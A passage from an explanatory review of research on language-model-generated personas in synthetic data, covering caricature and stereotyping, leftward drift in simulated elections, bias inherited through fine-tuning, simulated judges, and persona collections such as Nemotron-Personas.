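A score of 0 means the simulation is like anyone's text on the topic, and 1 means it is like the persona's text with no topic. If c were −0.2 for the topic, 0.3 for the persona and 0.1 for the simulation, the score would be 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6.

With GPT-4, almost every persona was easy to tell apart from "a person", so the exaggeration score was more informative. In simulated forum posts, this score was highest for non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas. When the topic was computers and electronics, the non-binary persona wrote about identity and activism, while "a person" wrote about computers.

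General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most caricature, and more specific versions of the same topic produced less. A narrow topic may reduce caricature in synthetic prompts by giving the persona less influence, as it did with Ge and colleagues' maths problems, but then the persona also adds less variety.

Text with a low caricature score can still contain stereotypes. Simulated posts by "a woman" scored low, but many contained gender stereotypes, including one that praised a new vacuum cleaner. The test also includes no data on how often real members of a group bring up their identity, so a high score doesn't prove that a portrayal is wrong.

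### Other ways to describe the person

Wang and colleagues tried replacing the identity label with a name, so that a model might answer as Darnell Pierre instead of as a Black man. Names often moved the answers closer to those of real Black men and women, with some exceptions, but helped less for White men and women. Names are more common than identity labels in the bylines of web text, so the result fits the explanation that models draw on text about a group. The test covered only two names for each of four groups, and a name cannot indicate some identities, such as having impaired vision.

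Raising the temperature did little to restore variety. At a setting of 1.4, GPT-4 produced gibberish but still matched people only on the measure that counts unusual words.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested different wordings of personas on five open models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. They combined five racial or ethnic categories with three genders into 15 groups. They used nine types of prompt, which combined three formats with three ways of describing identity. A prompt addressed the model directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), described the person in the third person, or gave the identity as an answer in an interview. It conveyed the identity with a label, a form-like list or a surname.

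Lutz and colleagues counted "marked words" in the self-descriptions and social media bios that the models wrote. These are words significantly more common in texts for one group than in texts for White or male personas. Texts for non-Binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas tended to have more marked words and be less varied. Typical words were "resilience" for Black personas, "heritage" for several non-White groups and "faith" for Middle Eastern personas.

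The study had no human self-descriptions for comparison. It assumes that self-descriptions shouldn't differ much by race or gender, so it shows that the models treat some groups as special cases, but not how accurate the portrayals are.

Surnames and the interview format reduced the number of marked words in all five models. With a label in the third person, OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8 per cent of the self-descriptions for Hispanic personas in a language other than English in response to an English prompt, but with the same label in an interview, it wrote all of them in English.

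Less stereotyped wording did not always come with more accurate opinions. On survey questions, the answers of the best model, OLMo-2-7B, were an average distance of 0.12 from real answers when the interview used a label or a list, and 0.14 when it used a surname. Random answers were 0.25 away. Names can also suggest the wrong person. For example, a surname common among Black Americans led a model to describe a history enthusiast from Paris.

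Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B did worse than random answers on the survey questions. In 88 per cent of cases, Llama-3.3-70B gave a single option a probability above 99.9 per cent. It was fairly good at identifying the majority opinion but gave minority opinions almost no probability.

### When the persona is only a seed

A developer who uses a persona only to seed a prompt can argue that differences between simulated and real groups matter little, because nobody claims that a maths problem written for "a nurse" represents nurses' views. Wang and colleagues themselves consider identity prompts easier to justify when they add variety than when they replace human participants.

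The reply is convincing for most of the data in Tülu 3 and PiKa, because their maths problems, coding questions and expert requests don't represent anyone's opinions. Stereotypes can still narrow the range of subjects, though.

Demographic labels may be unnecessary even for getting varied answers. Wang and colleagues asked the models three open-ended questions, including one about the possible harms of an app for renting other people's personalities. They compared demographic labels with star signs, personality types, political leanings and short personas about pets, food and hobbies. Every model could reach its highest number of distinct answers without demographic labels. The short personas did best with three of the four models, though one measure probably overstated their advantage because the answers often repeated details from the persona.

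The reply that personas are only seeds no longer works when the developer makes a claim about a group. Suppose a developer generates 1,000 requests from simulated blind users to test whether an assistant serves blind people well. The developer is then using the requests as a sample of what blind people need. If nearly all the requests are about screen readers and guide dogs, the assistant could pass the test and still fail blind people who want help with a tax form or a photograph.

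The reply also fails if the persona then plays the user or chooses between two answers. Leaving out simulated blind users who mention blindness in every message would avoid the caricature but also lose requests that mostly blind people make. Giving the generator real requests from blind people as examples would be a better starting point than giving it the label alone.

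## Political views and elections: how simulated personas lean

Politics is a good subject for checking simulated people because elections and large polls record what real people chose. A simulated population can go wrong in at least three ways. Its average can shift, putting every group too far left or right. Minority positions within a group can disappear. Or the simulation can tie views too rigidly to demographics, so that a person's politics follows from their job or race. In the following invented example, two groups of 100 people each choose between left, centre and right.

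| | Group A (left, centre, right) | Group B (left, centre, right) | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 50, 30, 20 | 20, 30, 50 | 70, 60, 70 |
| Shifted average | 70, 20, 10 | 40, 30, 30 | 110, 50, 40 |
| Minority positions missing | 30, 70, 0 | 0, 70, 30 | 30, 140, 30 |
| Stereotyped pairing | 65, 30, 5 | 5, 30, 65 | 70, 60, 70 |

Comparing the totals with a real election would reveal the shifted average but not the stereotyped pairing, where the totals are exactly right even though three quarters of group A's right-wing members are missing. A researcher who compares only left with right can also overlook missing minority positions, because the two sides still tie.

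### From census fields to life stories

*LLM Generated Persona Is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares four types of persona to test how the views of simulated Americans change as a language model writes more of the persona.

The simplest type, a meta persona, has only a few fields, such as age, sex, race and state, and is created without a model. Li and colleagues drew the fields from Census Bureau data on how these characteristics occur together. Drawing each one separately can produce implausible people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance.

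The other types build on the meta persona. One example starts with a 32-year-old Hispanic woman in Texas. For an objective persona, a model fills in a table of checkable facts, giving her a degree in business administration and a full-time job as a financial analyst. It has to choose entries such as occupation from Census Bureau categories. A subjective persona adds personality scores, quirks and political views. The woman corrects people's grammar, has moderate views and is an independent. For a descriptive persona, the model writes a free-form life story, which names her Elena Moreno and says she was deeply shaped by growing up in a Mexican-American household.

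Li and colleagues sampled 1,000 people per state and had models write personas of each type. To poll a persona, they gave a model the description and a multiple-choice question and told it to pick the answer that best suited the persona. Several prompts that encouraged neutrality made no substantial difference.

### The states turn blue

In the 2024 presidential election, Donald Trump won 31 of the 50 states. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and voted as them, the meta personas came closest to the real result. The simulated vote moved further towards the Democrats as the model wrote more of the persona, and with descriptive personas the Democratic candidate won every state. In Wyoming, where Trump won about 72 per cent of the vote, that result would require more than a fifth of the state's voters to switch sides.

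Li and colleagues also simulated the 2016 and 2020 elections. They thought the models might do better on these because their training data probably included the results, but the simulated vote drifted left in the same way.

To compare models, they scored each simulation by

alignment = 1 − W(p̂, p)

where p is the real vote, p̂ is the simulated vote and W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to match the other. For a single percentage, this is simply the difference. If a candidate really received 48 per cent and the simulation gave 80, the score would be 0.68.

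Li and colleagues had six models generate personas, then had each model simulate votes using every model's personas. The bias appeared across these combinations, so it doesn't depend on a model using personas it generated itself. However, four of the six models (two Llama models, Athene-70B and Nemotron-70B) are built on Meta's Llama, so the six are not fully independent.

The good result for the meta personas also calls for some caution. A persona that names the state gives a strong hint about who won there, so the model may get the state right without simulating individual voters well. And a census sample represents residents, many of whom don't vote. Neither problem explains the drift, though, since all four persona types start from the same people.

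The experiment doesn't show which part of the added text causes the drift. The subjective personas contain a party and an ideology that the model made up. If it makes up too many Democrats, the simulated vote will lean too Democratic even if the voting is unbiased. The personas also get longer from one type to the next. A useful control would be equally long personas containing only facts that real people reported about themselves.

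### Electric cars and La La Land

The drift also affected questions that have little to do with parties. Li and colleagues wrote 20 questions about climate, consumer choices, education, entertainment and technology. One was a choice between a $35,000 car that emits 90 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre and a $25,000 car that emits 150. As the model wrote more of the persona, more simulated people chose the cleaner, more expensive car. They also became more likely to rate the liberal arts above science and engineering, and to choose *La La Land* over *Transformers*.

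These questions had no human answers for comparison, so the results show that answers change with the type of persona but not which type is accurate. To compare simulated answers with those of real people, Li and colleagues used 500 questions from OpinionQA, a set of Pew Research Center surveys with the public's answers. They conclude that no existing way of writing personas reliably reproduces a society's opinions.

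The wording of the personas may explain this lean. Li and colleagues used a program to rate how positive and how subjective the personas were, and both ratings rose as the model wrote more of the text. In descriptive personas from Florida, common words included "love", "proud", "family", "community" and "heritage", while words about hardship or failure were absent. They suggest that a population of warm, community-minded, well-educated people leads the answering model towards progressive answers.

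This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation. Many real conservatives are proud of their family and community, so it isn't obvious that these words alone would produce Democratic votes. Rewriting the same life stories in a flat or gloomy tone and polling the personas again would test this directly.

The same cheerfulness appears in *Misalignment of LLM-Generated Personas with Human Perceptions in Low-Resource Settings*, in which Prama, Dodds and Danforth compared people in Bangladesh with eight simulated social personas, such as a Muslim and a political supporter. The simulated answers averaged 5.99 for positive sentiment, compared with 5.60 for the human answers, and did worst on empathy and credibility.

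### What a model adds to a personality test

*The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) shows which politics models invent for personas. The study gave five models 826 completed personality questionnaires, each with 24 yes-or-no questions. From the answers alone, the models had to describe a person, including age, gender, race, religion and political orientation. The table gives percentages, averaged over repeated runs. The last column is explained below.

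| Model | Conservative | Centrist | Progressive | Christian | White | Progressive, psychoticism at maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1 | 64.5 | 34.6 | 12.9 | 99.0 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 75.1 | 16.5 | 3.8 | 88.6 | 38.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.6 | 90.7 | 8.7 | 0.1 | 62.0 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.6 | 1.9 | 65.4 | 76.3 | 100.0 | 98.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 37.2 | 61.2 | 99.1 | 69.9 |

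Three of the models wrote almost no conservative personas. Most of the personas live in big American cities, and about a third or more of US adults call themselves conservative in polls. No model wrote a Muslim or Jewish persona.

There is no correct answer to compare these figures with, because no real people filled in the questionnaires. GPT-4o filled them in to simulate a group of mostly female 19-year-olds. But all five models received the same questionnaires, so the differences between them can only come from the models. Claude made 88 per cent of the personas women, while Llama 3.2 3B made none.

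The results for Llama 3.1 70B don't fully fit a general drift to the left. In this study it wrote more conservative personas than progressive ones, yet when Li and colleagues had it write life stories and vote as the people in them, the Democrats won everywhere. A model's lean evidently depends a great deal on the task, so a developer can't correct for it by subtracting a single published figure.

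Amidei and colleagues then changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait psychologists associate with aggression and antisocial behaviour. None of the five models produced any conservative personas from these answers, and all five produced a larger share of progressives than before. The share of LGBTQ+ personas rose from 30 to 94 per cent with GPT-4o and from 3 to 99 per cent with Claude.

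Some studies link higher psychoticism scores to liberal views, so part of the political shift could reflect a real tendency, but that tendency wouldn't make 97.7 per cent of people progressive. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to sexual orientation. This stereotyped pairing is particularly harmful because it connects a minority with antisocial traits.

The personas were otherwise quite faithful to the questionnaires. When the models retook the test as the people they had described, their scores were close to the originals, although GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 3B scored far below the maximum on psychoticism. A developer who checks only the traits in the prompt would find little wrong, because the bias is in the details that the prompt left open.

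### Persona Hub takes a political test

Most Persona Hub descriptions don't mention politics, so the generator has to infer the persona's politics. In *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues (2024) had four small open models answer the Political Compass Test as each of the 200,000 released personas. The test has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and the answers place the respondent on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. Most personas landed in the left-libertarian quadrant.

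In the later and larger study, Bernardelle and colleagues tested seven open models and found the same concentration in all of them. They also tried 20,000 personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a collection based on US population data, and most landed in the left-libertarian quarter too. Matching a collection to the census therefore doesn't remove the lean by itself. Models still write the descriptions and answer the questions.

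A left-libertarian score is weaker evidence of bias than a wrong election result. The middle of the compass isn't the position of the average voter, and the study has no human answers for comparison. The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. Rephrasing it moved the average position of Llama 3.1 70B's personas by 0.73 points, about half the typical distance between a persona and that average (1.45 points).

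Larger models spread the personas over more of the compass. Bernardelle and colleagues divided it into a grid and counted the cells that contained at least one persona. The share of occupied cells rose from 35 per cent with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to 49 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter version, but the average distance from the centre of the group fell slightly, from 1.52 to 1.45. The larger Llama model therefore places a few of the 200,000 personas in unusual positions, while the typical persona stays about as close to the group's centre as before. A developer who draws a few thousand personas is unlikely to get most of those unusual positions. With Qwen2.5, both measures rose with model size.

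The personas' themes affected their politics. Personas in the history theme scored further left on economics, and those in the business theme further right. These two groups differed most on a few statements, such as those about regulating companies and selling drinking water as a product. Personas in the political theme spread towards opposite corners. Real people in different occupations also differ politically, so the direction may well be right. Without a survey of real historians and business owners, the study can't show whether the models exaggerate the differences. Some persona descriptions also state a political view outright, such as one of a socialist historian from Oxford.

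### Adding a political label

Both studies also added the words "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to every persona to test whether right-wing personas are rare because the models can't write them or because the descriptions don't specify right-wing views. The table gives the average shift on the economic axis for the four models in both studies. Negative numbers are shifts to the left.

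| Model | Left-libertarian label, 2024 study | Left-libertarian label, later study | Right-authoritarian label, 2024 study | Right-authoritarian label, later study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −2.18 | +0.68 | +1.18 | +1.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.16 | −0.74 | +2.19 | +4.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.83 | +2.29 | +1.59 |
| Zephyr 7B | −1.99 | +1.12 | +1.60 | +1.82 |

The right-authoritarian label moved every model to the right in both studies. In the later study, it moved the three largest models about 5 points on the economic axis and 7 on the social axis. These models can therefore produce right-wing answers on request. A small test of GPT-5.1 with 100 personas showed a similar pattern.

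For all four small models, the economic effect of the left-libertarian label changed direction between the two studies. The later study used tidied-up persona descriptions, but the models, the questionnaire and the labels were essentially the same. Results this unstable are weak evidence of what small models associate with the left. The three larger models all moved left as intended, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. They moved less than with the right-authoritarian label, which isn't surprising because their personas were already on the left.

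### Liberals who want a bigger army

Adding a political label to personas can correct their average lean but still give every conservative persona the same standard set of conservative opinions. Real people's views are more mixed. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) found in Pew survey data that 44.5 per cent of Americans who call themselves liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

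One study tested whether models can write as personas that combine a demographic group with an opinion, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. A persona is incongruous if belonging to the group makes the opinion less likely in the survey data, and congruous if it makes the opinion more likely. The study used 60 opinions, 20 each for comparing liberals with conservatives, Black with White people, and men with women.

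Seven models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 2, wrote 50 statements for each persona. GPT-4 then judged whether each statement supported the assigned opinion or its opposite, and its judgements agreed closely with those of human raters. The table gives the percentage of statements that supported the assigned opinion.

| Subject of the opinions | Opinion only, no group | Congruous persona | Incongruous persona |
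|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models were 9.7 percentage points worse with incongruous personas. Naming a group that usually holds the opinion made almost no difference compared with naming no group, but naming one that usually rejects it lowered the political score by nearly 16 points, even though the prompt stated the opinion explicitly.

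In some failures, the model wrote the group's typical opinion. A model told to be a liberal who wants more military spending might argue for less. Other statements probably failed just because they were vague, since the judge had to choose a side even when a statement had little to do with the issue.

For training data, this is the same kind of error as the invented town in the car searches. A developer who stores these statements with their personas would have a record of a liberal hawk arguing for cuts. Discarding the failures would make the labels correct, but it would remove a larger share of the unusual personas than of the typical ones, leaving data more stereotyped than the original list of personas.

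The models that followed instructions best produced less varied statements. GPT-3.5 supported the assigned political opinion in 100 per cent of statements for congruous personas and 83.5 per cent for incongruous ones, better than any other model tested. But its statements for the same persona repeated much the same argument. Their average embedding distance was 0.19, compared with 0.54 for the most varied model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Tülu 2.

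Liu and colleagues also asked each model the original survey questions without a persona. The opinion a model chose matched the one it wrote more reliably in only 51.5 per cent of cases, barely above chance. A model's score on a test like the Political Compass may therefore be a poor predictor of the texts it writes for a training set. Developers have to read or classify synthetic conversations to find a lean in them.

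### An early success, and newer models

The best-known evidence in favour of simulated voters predates all of these studies. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-3 short first-person descriptions of Americans and asked it to complete their answers. GPT-3 reproduced many of the attitude patterns in US surveys, including differences between subgroups. The paper argued that a language model has many biases rather than a single one, each matching the outlook of a different group, and that the right description can elicit a given group's bias. It named this property algorithmic fidelity and called the simulated respondents silicon samples.

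These results conflict less than they seem to, because Argyle and colleagues' voting study took its descriptions from real survey respondents, not from a model. The descriptions included each person's own party and ideology, and party alone predicts most American votes. Suchecki and Florès note that a 2026 study by Sen and colleagues on the 2024 election found that adding such attitudes to the persona improved the simulated votes more consistently than anything else. So detail can help if it comes from real people, while the detail in Li and colleagues' life stories made the results worse. Argyle and colleagues also used GPT-3, a base model without the assistant training that tends to narrow a model's answers.

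Not every error is a shift to the left. Suchecki and Florès also cite Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who found that simulated answers are strongly biased on most topics, but in a direction that changes unpredictably from one topic to the next. Correcting all answers by the same amount would therefore improve some and worsen others.

The problem persists in newer models. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of producing silicon samples with GPT-5.4. The faster method was at least as good as the slower one, but both produced samples that differed meaningfully from real ones. Rennard and Xypolopoulos found that even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 handle combined identities badly. None of this work repeats Li and colleagues' comparison of persona types, so it is uncertain whether a current model would still predict a Democratic win in every state.

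Suchecki and Florès provide the clearest sign that unusual combinations of views are still missing. They measured how many independent directions people's answers to 15 attitude questions vary in, using what appears in statistics as the participation ratio:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Each λ is the variance along one of the separate directions in which the answers vary. PR would be 15 if the 15 questions were unrelated and varied equally, and 1 if one answer determined all the others. It was 9.67 for real Europeans, while for the personas built from them it was 5.03 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.31 with GPT-5-mini. A simulated person's other views are therefore much easier to predict from their view on one issue than a real person's are.

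A developer can correct a shifted average by including a larger share of conservative personas, or by stating a party in each persona. Neither change would restore mixed views, such as those of a conservative who wants stricter rules for companies or a liberal who wants a bigger army. The persona has to state those views, preferably copied from a real respondent, and someone has to check that the generated text expresses them.

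## Whether a trained model inherits the distortions of its personas

Distorted personas affect an assistant's users only if training passes the distortion on. How that could happen depends on what the persona was for. In SFT, developers usually train only on the assistant's answers, so training minimizes roughly

L = −Σ w(x) Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x)

Here x is a request or a conversation so far, y is an answer, w(x) is how common x is in the data, p(y|x) is how often y is the answer to x, and q is the model's own probability.

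A persona used only to seed a request affects which requests appear in the training data. Amidei and colleagues found that model-written personas are mostly young and educated, so an assistant trained on requests from them would see few questions about pensions. A simulated user can also affect the answers, because the assistant in the data adapts to that user. A simulated judge's mistakes become errors in the preference labels.

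### Real biographies mixed with synthetic ones

The most direct evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*. (They are a different group from the one that simulated US elections.) They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write synthetic examples, mixed these with real ones, and fine-tuned the same model on mixtures that were 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent synthetic. They call it "bias inheritance" when a model trained on synthetic data picks up or amplifies the bias in that data.

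In the gender experiments, the model learned to identify a person's profession from a biography. The real biographies came from the web and covered six professions, with half about men and half about women. For the synthetic biographies, some prompts specified a gender, a name, or a combination of age, gender and culture. Others described two colleagues, such as a man and a woman at the same hospital, and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". A neutral prompt gave only the profession, so it works as a no-persona control.

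The model became better at recognizing men's professions and worse at recognizing women's with every type of prompt and every share of synthetic data. Its behaviour also changed on tasks it hadn't trained on. It recommended higher salaries for both sexes, but the increase was larger for men with nearly all the prompts. When it chose among eight candidates who differed only in name, it picked Spanish names more often than before and Arabic names less often.

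The neutral prompt led to the widest gaps in hiring, so personas may not be the cause. A shortage of women in the data doesn't explain the gaps either, because with the neutral prompt Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in every profession except architecture. The content of the biographies probably matters more than the number for each sex. The training set stayed at 3,600 examples, so each synthetic biography replaced a real one, and some of the lost accuracy may come from having less real data.

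The cultural experiments are closer to persona conditioning, because the model answered survey questions as, for example, "a person influenced by Spanish culture". Its answers went into the training data alongside averages of real people's answers. The simulated answers were further from the real ones for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Spanish and Portuguese. After training with 20 or 50 per cent synthetic data, the model used more negative adjectives in stories about characters with Arabic names, but its stories about characters with Spanish names became less negative.

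The model also got worse at detecting insults, misogyny and homophobia, even when only a small share of its training data was synthetic. When that share was 10 or 20 per cent, it got better at detecting spam, vulgar language and hate speech. The stories are better evidence of inheritance than these scores, which measure how well the model recognizes abuse, not whether it holds stereotypes.

### The direction depends on the model

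In a larger test with GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with synthetic ones, and the effect reversed. Recommended salaries rose for women and fell for men, and the model chose women more often in hiring. Four Qwen3 models shifted towards men, as Llama had, and a small DeepSeek model shifted towards women. Li and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o-mini's training to be fair and inclusive caused its reversal.

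A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the shift from knowing only that the data is synthetic. In the main experiments, each model learned from its own text. Developers more often have a strong model write data for a weaker one, as Tülu 3 and PiKa did with GPT-4o and Llama, and the study doesn't show which model's lean would dominate in that setup.

The shift can also build up. When Li and colleagues repeated the Llama experiment over several rounds, with half the data synthetic each time, the salary gap kept widening. The model eventually became worse at recognizing both men's and women's professions.

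### Three partial remedies

Li and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the inherited bias. One was to put a warning before each synthetic text that it might contain bias. Another was to blank out words that reveal gender or culture. The third added a term to the loss:

L(align) = (mean φ(real) − mean φ(synthetic))²

Here φ is the model's internal representation of an example, so the term penalizes the model for representing real and synthetic text differently on average.

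The warning worked best for naming professions, and the extra loss term worked best for salaries and hiring, mainly when the share of synthetic data was small. Blanking out words was generally less effective against gender bias. With GPT-4o-mini, it narrowed the gap between men and women but didn't close it.

None of the three helped much with answers given in the persona of someone from a single culture. The questions in these examples matched the real data and only the answers differed, so there was little obvious to flag or remove. Matching averages also can't detect flattening that leaves the averages unchanged.

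### What assistants pick up from simulated users

Suh and colleagues provide the best evidence that an assistant adapts to the particular habits of the users it trains with. They compared an assistant trained with a model role-playing personas such as "be impatient" to one trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real messages, scoring both out of 100 in conversations with several kinds of simulated user. With role-playing users, the persona-trained assistant scored 83.8, only a point below the other. With a new simulator, fine-tuned on messages from a later period, the gap grew to 6 points (76.8 against 82.8).

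The weakness also appeared with real people, at least for assistants trained with plain role-playing users. In a study with 283 participants, such an assistant beat the untrained version only 50.6 per cent of the time, while the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat it 58.1 per cent of the time. The study did not include the assistant trained with persona-conditioned users.

The experiment shows that training with unrealistic users makes an assistant less adaptable. It doesn't show whether stereotyped users make an assistant prejudiced, since none of these personas had an age, race or politics, but such an effect is plausible. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users are especially poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English when developers test an assistant. If developers also train an assistant with such users, it might learn from a poor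 imitation of these speakers, but the study covers only testing.

### Preference pairs from 1,586 simulated Americans

In *PERSONA*, a testbed for methods that adapt assistants to people with different values, a simulated person's values determine the training label. To create its 1,586 personas, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started from individual records in the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and had GPT-4 discard implausible combinations, about 8.5 per cent of the total. They added personality scores, core values and quirks drawn from statistics and lists, and GPT-4 filled in open-ended details such as lifestyle.

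The questions came from PRISM, a collection of conversations that people in many countries had with language models. Castricato and colleagues kept 3,868 questions that seemed likely to divide opinion and assigned them to personas at random. If they had matched questions to the personas likely to ask them, a model could have learned to link a topic with one group and adopt that group's opinion.

For each pairing, GPT-4 first answered the question without being given the persona, then rewrote its answer to reflect the persona's values. Castricato and colleagues labelled the rewrite as the preferred answer. The dataset has 200 pairs per persona and 317,200 in total, half of them for training.

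The simulated person never chooses between the two answers, so if GPT-4 wrongly assumes that a devout rural grandmother wants a sermon, the sermon still gets the "preferred" label. When GPT-4 later judged the pairs in the role of each persona, it agreed with the labels 96 per cent of the time. But GPT-4 had also written both answers, so this mainly shows that it is consistent with itself.

The check against humans involved 80 people recruited online. Each imitated one of 20 personas and chose between answers to ten questions. Agreement between GPT-4 and the majority choice, corrected for chance, was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. But these people were guessing what someone else would prefer, like the outsiders in the study by Wang and colleagues, so a stereotype they shared with GPT-4 would have raised the agreement. Castricato and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may not match real preferences,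 and that role-playing may work less well for marginalized groups. They didn't train a model on the pairs.

### Simulated judges and the people they represent

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, compared simulated judges with real members of the groups. They had 23 open models rate texts for offensiveness, politeness or intimacy on a five-point scale, with and without a demographic profile, and compared the results with 43,402 ratings by 971 people. Their score is

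s = 1 − W/4

where W is again the Wasserstein distance, here between the model's ratings and the group's.

Without a profile, the models' ratings matched those of White and college-educated people best, so leaving out the persona doesn't make a model a neutral judge. Adding a profile often worsened the match on offensiveness. When assistant models judged as a Black person, their match with Black raters fell by 0.074, equivalent to moving about 30 per cent of the probability one step further from the real ratings. The fall was 0.087 for profiles of Black women.

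The models exaggerated how much groups differed from the average rater. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters found the comments 0.052 more offensive than the average rater did, but giving the models a Black rater's profile raised their ratings by 0.080. Women differed from the average by only 0.003, but a woman's profile raised the models' ratings by 0.039. On politeness, profiles often improved the match with human ratings, but mostly because the models rated the emails too low without a profile and almost any profile raised their ratings.

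Occhipinti and colleagues tested 11 models both before and after assistant training. Profiles improved the average match for every racial and gender group before that training, but afterwards they improved it only for White people and men and lowered it for Black people, Asian people and women. Assistant training is therefore a likely source of the problem, and developers normally use assistant models as judges.

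Researchers have studied whether a model trained on such labels would repeat their errors, but only without personas. In *Cyborg Data* (2025), a model learned to grade essays from a mixture of human grades and a harsher model's grades. The larger the harsher model's share, the lower the trained model graded every demographic group. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) similarly traces preference models' excessive bias toward certain stylistic features to imbalances in their training pairs. Both results suggest that systematic errors in labels survive training. But errors that differ between groups might partly cancel out if the trained model can't tell which group a label represents.

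*FSPO* (2025) describes a way to avoid stereotyped labels when training a model to adapt to individuals. The method picks the preferred one of two opposing answers at random, then has a model revise the persona to fit. In principle this allows any combination of opinions. But real people's opinions are not random, so in avoiding overly rigid pairings the method may make them too loose.

### Personas against real survey answers

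Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, come closest to following the whole process from persona to trained model. They turned answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which has national samples from 92 countries, into preference pairs. For India, they also made pairs from about 1,300 Persona Hub personas whose descriptions contain "india", using the same generators and steps.

Agarwal and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each set with DPO and gave it 900 dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward performance. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 7 on nine cultural dimensions. They compared these scores with India's scores in GLOBE, a separate study of middle managers.

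| Training data | Average error | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | – |
| Persona Hub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | −7.0% |
| Survey answers, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | −18.1% |
| Survey answers, about 18,000 pairs | 0.943 | −27.7% |

Training on the persona data moved the model closer to India's value profile, despite any distortions in the personas. Training on the same number of pairs with real answers worked much better.

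Agarwal and colleagues attribute the difference to the survey answers, but the people differed too, since the survey sample matched India's population by sex, age and education. Pairs generated from the survey respondents' demographics, without their answers, would separate the two explanations. The study also had no version without personas, so part of the 7 per cent may come simply from training on Indian situations.

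Training can also flatten differences that are present in the data. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country from the survey-based pairs for five countries 78 per cent of the time, close to the 89 per cent it achieved with the original answers. But models trained separately on each country differed from one another by only 0.089 points on average, which is 18 per cent of the 0.494-point average difference between the countries themselves. SFT preserved 23 per cent of the variation after one pass through the data and 30 per cent after two, so some of the loss probably occurred because the models had moved little from their shared starting point.

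### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to train an assistant on persona-conditioned conversations and then measure its political leaning. The claim that an assistant would inherit the leftward drift of simulated voters is therefore an inference, as is the claim that training on caricatured users would lead it to treat real members of a group differently.

To test this, researchers could train the same model separately on four datasets of equal size, with the same generator and the same model writing the answers. The first would use no personas, the second would use model-written personas, and the third would use those same personas with their group labels shuffled. Shuffling would keep most of the variety but break the link between a group and its supposed traits. The fourth would use personas built from real people's answers. They would repeat the comparison with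 the persona as seed, as simulated user and as judge. For the judge, they would also collect choices from real members of each group on the same pairs.

They could then calculate how much of a lean survives training:

T = (m₁ − m₀) / (d₁ − d₀)

Here d₁ and d₀ are the percentages of left-leaning statements in the data with and without personas, and m₁ and m₀ are the percentages in the trained models' answers. If personas raised the percentage from 50 to 60 in the data and from 51 to 53 in the answers, T would be 0.2. The answers should include free text on ordinary requests as well as survey choices, because Liu and colleagues found that a model's survey choices poorly predict what it writes.

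## Nemotron-Personas and Persona Generators: matching a population or covering its range

A developer who doesn't want to pass on a persona collection's biases can start by changing who is in it. Two projects do this with different aims. Nemotron-Personas, which NVIDIA first released in June 2025, tries to match a population by making each kind of person as common in the collection as in the country. *Persona Generators*, which Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026 and later revised, tries to cover the population's full range of opinions and traits, including those that are rare among real people.

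Matching a population and covering its range conflict whenever a kind of person is rare. Suppose a developer is building a health assistant, and one person in a thousand has very low trust in doctors. Each of these two invented samples has 1,000 personas.

| Trust in doctors | Very low | Low | Middling | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample that matches the population | 1 | 49 | 250 | 500 | 200 |
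| Sample that covers the range | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |

If the developer draws the first sample at random, it will contain on average one persona with very low trust, and about 37 per cent of such samples will contain none (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). One persona is too few to train or test an assistant on. The second sample has 200 such personas, but anyone who read it as a poll would conclude that 40 per cent of people have low or very low trust in doctors, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

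### Demographics from the census, descriptions from a model

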